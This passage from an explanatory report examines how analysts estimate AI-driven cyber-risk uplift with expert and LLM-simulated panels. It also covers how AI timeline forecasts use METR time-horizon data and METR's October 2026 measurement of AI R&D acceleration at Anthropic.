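**Attack steps.** SaferAI broke down an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics". These include initial access (getting in), privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers) and lateral movement (spreading to other machines). The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous one succeeded, and the model multiplies the estimates. If each of six steps succeeds 60% of the time, the attack succeeds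 4.7% of the time. Raising each step to 70% more than doubles that, to 11.8%.

Where an attacker can try two independent methods for the same step, and either is enough, the model uses

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

**Baseline values.** The next task is to estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI. SaferAI took these values from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, mostly covering the two or three years before AI was common among criminals. One security expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the corrections.

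To test whether such a review catches errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a review can catch gross errors, but the test covered only one person and three numbers, and he might have missed a subtler falsification. The success rates of individual steps are particularly hard to check, because attackers rarely report their failures and victims can only report attacks they notice. Any mistake in the baseline also affects the uplift estimates, because the experts saw the baseline before they gave their own numbers.

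SaferAI looked at more than 20 capability benchmarks as possible indicators and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench's puzzles can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither benchmark tests the manipulation of people, which several of the scenarios depend on, so the experts had to infer an AI system's skill at deceiving employees from its skill at breaking software.

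SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to give estimates. Murray and colleagues call them a convenience sample. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters running the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. A typical question was how likely a gang is to succeed at one step if it has full access to an AI system that can solve a given task but nothing harder. "Can solve" means that the AI succeeds more than 90% of the time on that task and on easier ones.

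The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. Each estimate needed a range, a confidence level and reasons, and the experts had to go through them all again in the second round. This single scenario took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

SaferAI shortened the elicitation by leaving out every factor with a baseline of at least 85%. This is sensible for one factor, because raising its probability to 100% would multiply the total by at most 1.18. But three such factors together could multiply it by 1.63, so a modeller should count how many the rule removes.

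**Simulation.** For each expert and factor, the analysts fit a probability distribution to the best guess and range. Factors without a natural upper limit, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, get a PERT distribution, whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the damage could be anywhere from $50,000 to $900,000 and is most likely to be $100,000, the mean is $225,000, more than double the most likely value because of the long upper tail.

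A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. In each draw, it picks one expert at random and uses only that person's distributions, which preserves each expert's overall view. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles both the number of attacks and the damage from each, and another thinks it changes neither. Their estimates of total damage are 4 times and 1 times the baseline, with a mean of 2.5. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, it would mix their estimates half the time, lowering the mean to 2.25 and making both experts' totals less common.

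### What the models estimate

In the ransomware scenario, the experts' estimates imply that losses and the uncertainty about them both rise with every increase in AI ability. SaferAI singles out two levels of ability: the best systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that solves both benchmarks completely. At both levels the distribution is very lopsided, and fewer than a quarter of the simulated results reach the mean increase in losses.

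A few high estimates can produce this. If eight experts expected losses to double and one expected them to grow a hundredfold, the mean increase would be nearly thirteenfold. As with AI Impacts' survey, a decision-maker should see the mean, the median and the spread between experts, because the mean alone may mostly reflect one or two people.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of gangs, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. A few answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline he was supposed to start from, and another gave the same value for every level of AI.

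SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine, with a mean of 0.38. It gives some indication of humility but not of accuracy, because the whole group may be wrong. Seed questions like Cooke's would have tested accuracy. SaferAI gave its experts some calibration exercises but weighted their answers equally.

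Estimating each step separately revealed a change that a single total could not show. Without AI, gaining administrator privileges hinders gangs more than spreading through the network does, but with the AI of late 2025, spreading is the greater obstacle. A defender who believes the estimates would move some effort from protecting administrator privileges to limiting spread through the network.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, so the overall results are weaker evidence. With the AI of October 2025, estimated losses are above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase is for amateur phishing. SaferAI picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so these results don't show that AI helps with most cyberattacks.

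In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, AI appears to reduce losses. The language model's rationale was that current tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that its estimates often left out the long tails of the baseline ranges and used narrow, symmetrical ranges instead. In the PERT example above, changing the range from $50,000–$900,000 to $50,000–$150,000 lowers the mean from $225,000 to $100,000, although the most likely value stays the same. At least some of the apparent reduction is therefore probably an artefact of the narrower ranges.

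All nine risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up. But the experts were estimating averages, and people find it hard to allow for rare, enormous losses in an average, which pushes the estimates down. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers comparisons between scenarios more useful. Those comparisons also need caution, because a language model supplied the figures for eight of the nine risk models.

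Comparing the models with later events would test them better than asking more people. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before an uplift study begins. They also mention a prediction from one model that security companies could check: once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. If this doesn't happen, something in the model is wrong, but even if it does, AI may not be the cause, because attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at the same time.

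### Many small questions or one large one

A critic of SaferAI's approach proposed a much simpler alternative, which was to give the experts a description of the AI system and everything it can do, then ask what yearly damage they expect. He guessed that this would give a better estimate than multiplying the answers to dozens of small questions, even if those questions described the AI just as fully.

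His main reason is that the factors affect one another. When an attack becomes more profitable, more criminals attempt it, so the number of attacks depends on the chance of success. As losses grow, companies spend more on defence, the easiest victims have already been hit, and governments might step in. An expert who answers the single large question can account for these effects, but multiplying separate estimates leaves them out unless the modeller adds them explicitly.

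SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. It also pointed to a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 where breaking a question into parts improved the answers. Experts who face one broad question may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. A defender also can't tell from a single number for total damage which step to work on.

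The critic wasn't persuaded by the point about agreement, and he seems to be right. If experts agree on every small question but would disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how the answers combine. The modeller has chosen one way of combining them, so the narrow range of results hides that disagreement. Easier agreement is a benefit only if the experts also accept the model.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a question down has drawbacks. An expert can judge whether a state's hackers will get into a network from experience of how often such hackers succeed, without knowing which route they would use. A breakdown into specific routes will always miss some. Experts may also picture different routes for different steps, so the combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind.

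Errors can also compound. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 10%, the product is too high by a factor of 2.6. Independent errors would partly cancel, but we have no reason to expect independence when the same nine people estimate every factor from the same briefing. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a direct estimate five times as large as the product of the probabilities they assigned to its premises, which shows how far the two methods can diverge.

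None of this shows which approach is more accurate for cybercrime, and SaferAI concedes that it hasn't tested the question. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad one to find where the detailed model is unrealistic, but it hasn't had the money or the experts' time. The test would take fairly little extra work compared with the original study, because it adds only one question per level of AI. A better version would compare both estimates with a figure that will be published later, such as next year's reported ransomware losses, to see which was closer.

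LEAP's forecasts of total cybercrime losses are an example of the broad question, but they can't be used to check SaferAI's models because the nine scenarios cover only an unknown part of cybercrime. Until someone runs the comparison, the detailed model is better suited to deciding where to defend, and its total deserves no more trust than a direct estimate by the same experts.

### SaferAI's simulated panel

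Consulting nine experts for one scenario is already a lot of work, and SaferAI needed thousands of estimates. It therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, play five security experts with different backgrounds. For each question, the model analyses what a benchmark task requires, gives a first estimate, checks whether its range is reasonable, and gives a final answer. A second round made little difference, so the team dropped it. One human expert reviewed all the answers for implausible ones.

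In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula for the yearly loss contains three quantities, and if each were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. Human estimates of the total increase in losses were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones, even though the two groups agreed closely on most of the inputs.

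The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' and were sometimes lower for a more capable AI than for a less capable one. That contradicts the instructions, under which an AI that can solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones. The language model may have judged the difficulty of the tasks better than SaferAI did in its ranking. It may also have focused on how relevant each task was to the attack and forgotten that the AI could solve the easier tasks too.

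In another check in the methodology paper, the language model's estimates based on Cybench results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points from its estimates based on BountyBench results for the same AI systems. Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator is internally consistent, though its estimates could still be systematically wrong.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. In their version of Delphi, language models play both the facilitator and the five experts.

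Nobody knows the true values of most risk parameters, so the study began with numbers that can be checked. It took the published scores of AI agents on three security benchmarks, withheld one score at a time, and asked a panel to predict it from the others. The panels used either GPT-5.1 from OpenAI or Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

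The panels needed the names of the agents to do this. When the researchers hid the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, the third benchmark. A panel that knows nothing can produce a negative correlation because it will guess something close to the average of the remaining scores, and withholding a high score lowers that average. Showing the panels the agents' names restored most of the accuracy.

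So the language models can roughly estimate how capable other AI systems are and can interpolate between known scores. This is useful, but it is a different skill from judging how many criminals would take up ransomware if they had a better AI. The test is like a set of seed questions that covers only part of the panel's task. Good answers are a reason to trust the panel on an AI system's technical ability, but a much weaker reason to trust it on criminals' behaviour. The record of AI forecasting systems on real events is a separate matter.

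The ranges did worse than the central estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels had not called them 90% ranges, so this isn't exactly a failure of calibration, but a modeller who entered them as 90% ranges would be far too confident.

The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts, starting with SaferAI's pilot on malware. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the first human panel's on average. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher than either panel's. Agreement with one panel can't show that an estimate is right when another panel, chosen for the same job, disagrees.

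In the second study, SaferAI's ransomware scenario, both simulated panels gave probabilities close to the human medians. For the number of gangs and attempts, GPT-5.1 stayed near the humans' pre-AI figures, while Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the humans did at the higher levels of ability.

Both panels also estimated the ransom far too low, below even the value without AI. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. When the researchers clarified which figure the question meant and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level, and Claude Opus 4.1's were at most 1.7 times the human median.

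Simulated panels have the advantage that a modeller can read the reasons, find the misunderstanding and repeat the question the same day, which is hardly possible with nine busy professionals. But the researchers already knew the human answer when they changed the wording. If a modeller corrects only the questions on which the simulation disagrees with people, agreement will improve even if other misunderstandings remain. It would be safer to review all the questions for ambiguity before looking at the human answers.

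In the third study, the ice-sheet elicitation, the human experts' median for 2050 under strong warming was 120 mm of sea-level rise, while both simulated panels gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels matched people best close to known values and diverged from them on longer extrapolations. Modellers most need experts for these longer extrapolations, because the baseline data already give a fair answer near the known values.

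When the researchers also gave GPT-5.1 ice sheet measurements from after 2018, which the human experts could not have seen, its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A human panel from 2019 can't be updated so easily. It isn't known whether the new estimates are better, but the modeller can see how much they depend on the recent data.

Five simulated experts provide less information than five human experts would. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by only 2.4 points per question in the first round, and by 0.5 points after the facilitator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on two different language models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. In the malware study, replacing the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimate by only two or three points.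 A persona evidently adds little knowledge, and panel members simulated by the same model are likely to share that model's errors.

For that reason, a modeller shouldn't use the final spread of a simulated panel as an uncertainty range. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models. These are better warning signs, but two language models can still be wrong in the same direction, as both were about the ransom.

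## Measured trends and outside measurements in timeline models

Expert panels disagree most on long extrapolations, so some modellers prefer to extend a measured trend. The AI Futures Project built its timeline models around METR's time-horizon measurements. In November 2026 it had to decide how to handle an outside measurement that was very unlikely under its current model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

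METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Most capability benchmarks are useful for only a few years before AI systems solve nearly everything in them, and scores on the next benchmark aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR grades each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it.

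An AI system then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the system succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

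The hour in a one-hour horizon describes how hard the task is for people, not how long the AI works. The AI may finish in two minutes. A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do most jobs. Second Thoughts complains that many readers took METR's original study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, when the study provides little evidence about that.

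A modeller also has to state which success rate a horizon refers to. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%.

METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, according to Todd, so METR has few tasks hard enough to measure a very capable system. If β is 1, systems with horizons of 16 and 40 hours would succeed on 94% and 98% of one-hour tasks, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. They would succeed on 35% and 57% of 30-hour tasks, but telling them apart would take many tasks of about that length. Todd inferred a horizon of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from its score on another index, whereas METR reported only that the horizon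 was at least 16 hours.

The problem persists. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### How the fitting window changes a forecast

METR's fit to models from 2019–2025 gives a time-horizon doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about 3.4-fold a year. In its January 2026 table, a fit to models released since 2024 gives 89 days, or about 17-fold a year. When doubling times are this short, even small differences between them change annual growth substantially. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised trend, uses 3.5 months instead of 89 days, which gives only about tenfold growth a year.

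To turn a doubling time D into a date, the modeller calculates

waiting time = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Starting from there, the two fits give these dates:

| Target horizon, in working time | Doublings needed | At 207 days per doubling | At 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
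| One week (40 hours) | 3.0 | August 2027 | August 2026 |
| One month (167 hours) | 5.1 | October 2028 | February 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | October 2030 | January 2028 |

The gap between the forecasts grows from one year to nearly three, although both start from the same measurement and assume a constant doubling time. The choice of window affects the dates more than a large error in the starting measurement would. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.5 hours, each date would move later by one doubling time, which is 207 days in one forecast and 89 days in the other.

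Neither window is obviously right. The long one averages over years when developers built AI differently, while the short one rests on fewer models. *METR Time Horizons* reports that only six data points supported a possible 2024 speed-up in progress when METR first noted it. Later releases supported it too, but a modeller who had switched to the faster rate immediately would have been relying on very little evidence.

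One way to choose between curves is to test how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of capability, comparing a straight trend with curves that bend upwards. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem before answering. If that explanation is right, the data may contain a single change of pace rather than a continuing acceleration, and a straight line through the recent points would then give a better forecast than a curve that keeps bending upwards. But the test can't settle which curve will hold beyond the data, and two curves that predict the left-out points equally well may reach the same level of capability years apart.

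### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The project also published a timelines model for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

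The model had two versions. The time-horizon version extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps version first estimated when AI would reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour research problems. It then added time for each difference between those problems and real engineering, such as working in a huge codebase or without quick feedback. Both versions shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

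Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied their own numbers for the benchmarks-and-gaps version. Their median for a superhuman coder was in the early 2030s, several years later than the builders' medians. This comparison was cleaner than Hadshar's with the XPT because the forecasters estimated the model's own inputs, so nobody had to convert answers to other questions. Everyone also used the same model structure, so the difference had to come from how long they thought the steps would take. But FutureSearch was a partner in the project, so its forecasters were only partly outsiders, and people who fill in the steps of somebody else's model can't easily point out that a step is missing.

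The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name. Much of it concerned a faster-than-exponential curve to which the model gave substantial weight. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for n doublings is

10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10D, where D is the length of the first doubling, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

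The starting point therefore has little effect on the forecast, which is strange for a model supposedly based on measured horizons. Going from one hour to one working year takes 31 months on this curve. Starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, adds only ten months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same change would add 53 months. A modeller could have used a wildly wrong measurement of current AI and still forecast a superhuman coder within a few years.

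titotal also argued that the evidence for the curve was weak. Running it backwards gave a poor match to METR's earlier results, and several other curves fitted the same data but led to very different dates. The exact 10% came from the builders' judgement rather than a measurement. Monte Carlo simulation did not solve this, since it varied the parameters within the builders' chosen curves and left out many curves that they had not considered.

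Lifland, one of the builders, accepted some of these criticisms and agreed to make several changes to the model's write-up, but he disagreed about the method. The builders thought that, since people have to plan for advanced AI anyway, a model with openly stated guesses was better than guesses nobody could inspect. In defense of the curve, they argued that later doublings may be easier than early ones, because a person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one. An AI that can do anything a human expert can, given enough time, arguably has no finite horizon.

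That argument reasonably supports the idea that doublings eventually get faster, but not that each takes 10% less time than the last or that the speeding-up had begun by 2025. Those two assumptions determined the date. A modeller could at least report the result separately for each curve, so that readers can see how much of an early median comes from the choice of curve alone.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. One of titotal's readers identified this parameter as the one to watch. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Within a year, an outside measurement cast doubt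 on that assumption.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Few outsiders can see how fast an AI company is improving its unreleased models. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, code output and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

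The most precise evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased internal models.

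The ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warns progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 with the same recent data. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks.

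METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. To obtain the effect of AI alone, a modeller can split the factor of two by multiplication:

2^0.8 = 1.74, and 2^0.2 = 1.15 for everything else.

AI's part of the acceleration and the remaining part multiply to two. Adding them instead gives a slightly higher answer for AI's part, 1.8, because 80% of a 100% increase is an 80% increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to METR, uses 1.7. The uncertainty in METR's figures matters far more than the choice between multiplying and adding. At METR's alternatives of 1.3 and 3, the same 80% share gives 1.2 and 2.4. If the total is two but AI caused only half the acceleration,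 the answer is 1.4.

Speeding up progress 1.7 times also requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what each employee produces. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and AI assistants mostly add to the labour. If progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, AI would have to make staff 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7 times.

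Staff estimates are even higher: employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Under the square-root assumption, a true 12-fold gain would make progress 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's whole range. In an earlier review from May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way the questions were framed.

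Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. All the models implied that coding agents alone more than doubled researcher output, though Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about the value of a line of code is the obvious weak point, since AI may write longer code for the same job.

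Anthropic's published estimates seem at first to contradict METR's. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). In September it again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

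These figures are closer than they appear from the headlines. METR's factor of two includes acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's twofold test counts only acceleration due to AI. METR's comparable figure is about 1.7 or 1.8, between Anthropic's lower limit of 1.5 and the factor of two that Anthropic says it hasn't reached. METR's measurement also runs to October, and the speed-up may have grown by then.

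METR and Anthropic still disagree about how much warning the data justified. METR thinks the public August report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The threshold is two and the range runs from 1.2 to 2.4, so two careful analysts can easily reach different verdicts from the same data.

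Readers can't settle the matter for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, though he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

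### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues published their response five days after METR's report. It focuses on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the team had published forecasts from the AI Futures Model using each member's own settings. Daniel Kokotajlo's were the most aggressive, giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even with his settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

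The team kept the model and its parameter ranges but filtered out the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The median date in the remaining runs is February 2027.

As in Davidson's simulation, excluding runs shifts the parameters. AI in the remaining runs tends to have better research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the median remaining run, AI already matches a median human researcher's taste in September 2026. Once AI is that good and is also improving the next generation of AI, it surpasses the best researchers within a few months.

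The team then added an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. The median moved later, even though the estimate was further evidence that AI was helping, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been growing even faster than an increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Two invented runs show why this matters. In one, AI adds 10% to the pace of progress in May and 70% in November, a sevenfold increase in its contribution. In the other, it adds 20% in May and 70% in November, a 3.5-fold increase. If the contributions keep growing by the same factors for six more months, AI speeds up progress 5.9 times in the first run and 3.5 times in the second. The November figure can't distinguish between the runs because it is the same in both. The May figure fits the slower run better, so including it makes the forecast later.

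Lifland and colleagues also made several simple extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
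| Exponential growth in staff's reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. For the capability index, the two dates depend on whether the staff's reported gains are accurate or AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate measurements would be.

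After considering all of this, every member of the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. Their largest single reason was METR's report. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, which supports extending the trends, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

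The filter is probably too strict, because it treats 1.7 as certain when METR's range includes 1.2. An analyst could instead keep every run and weight each one by the probability that METR would have reported its figure if that run were true.

Suppose 96 of 100 runs have a speed-up of 1.2 and four have 1.7. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total is an 80% interval, with bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, its report is about 2.4 times as likely when the truth is 1.7 as when it is 1.2. The four fast runs then get

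4 × 2.4 / (96 + 4 × 2.4) = 9% of the weight.

With the narrower interval for the index (1.5 to 2.8), the report is nearly 30 times as likely under the fast runs as under the others, and the fast runs get about 55% of the weight. A strict filter gives them 100%.

The wider range seems more suitable here, because the narrow one covers only the statistical error in the index, not the uncertainty about whether the index reflects useful progress and how much of that progress AI caused. Running METR's number through the original model therefore wouldn't be enough to justify a median of February 2027. To defend a date in 2027, the team also needs its other evidence, or a reason to think the model made fast runs too rare.

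### Correcting a parameter or changing the structure

Lifland and colleagues looked for that reason by considering both different parameter values and changes to the model itself, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Their caution seems right, because it is hard to tell from one measurement why a prediction failed.

A parameter is easiest to correct when somebody has measured it directly. Epoch AI's data on training costs inform only the growth of spending in Cotra's model, so a modeller can replace that number and leave the rest alone. METR's speed-up is harder to use for a correction because the AI Futures Model calculates the speed-up from many inputs. A run of the model can reach a speed-up of 1.7 if AI codes better than expected, if it has better research taste, or if coding was holding back research more than the modellers thought. Each explanation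 gives the same figure for November 2026 but could lead to a different date for a superhuman researcher.

Sometimes no value of a parameter can make a model match an outside measurement. Suppose a model assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and that coding takes up 30% of research time. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, the other 70% remains, so research can go at most 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. A reliable measurement of a 1.7-fold speedup would rule this model out, however accurate its estimate of AI's coding ability. Either the 30% is wrong or AI is also helping with something the model leaves out.

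The AI Futures Model is not in that position, because a few of its runs did reach 1.7. An analyst can still ask whether a different model would have made the measurement less surprising. Suppose she starts with 80% confidence in the model's structure and 20% in a rival, and the rival had given a 30% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7. Taking the measurement at face value, her confidence in the original should fall to

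0.80 × 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 35%.

Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right, so it produces a forecast however badly the model as a whole has done. An analyst should report the share of runs that survived along with the new median. A forecast based on half the runs is a modest revision, but one based on less than 4% depends on the extreme ends of ranges that the modellers may never have examined closely.

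The surviving runs also imply that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which can be checked against other evidence. METR's interviews give some reason to doubt it, since Anthropic's staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant rather than by working fully autonomously. McCandlish likewise summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both can be true, because a median researcher may not make the most important contributions either. But if AI turned out to have much worse taste than the surviving runs assume, something else must have caused the speed-up, and the filter would have selected runs that were right about November for the wrong reason.

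The May estimate is useful for the same purpose. Two measurements constrain both the size of the speed-up and how fast it grows, so fewer wrong explanations fit them. They still can't determine all the parameters of a model this complicated. A third measurement, perhaps in spring 2027, would be a better test than either of the first two if the team published its filtered runs' predictions before seeing the result.

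Some forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a claim about the value of AI assistance at Anthropic. Its author thought a fourfold gain very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. He defined a fourfold gain as one where the company would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. A commitment like this makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later, or to claim that any new number supports a conclusion the forecaster already favoured.

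METR's measurement doesn't show that titotal was wrong about the 2025 model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, so the scenario's picture of 2026 now looks too slow in this respect. But titotal questioned whether the evidence available in 2025 supported a particular curve. That curve reaches infinity within 45 months from almost any starting point, so it would have predicted rapid progress whatever METR had measured. The December 2025 model was better justified in some ways but still predicted the speed-up badly. If its builders now raise the early speed-ups to fit METR's estimate, they will reverse one of the main changes that had made its dates later, based on a report whose best evidence remains confidential.

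## Official projections of electricity demand and economic growth

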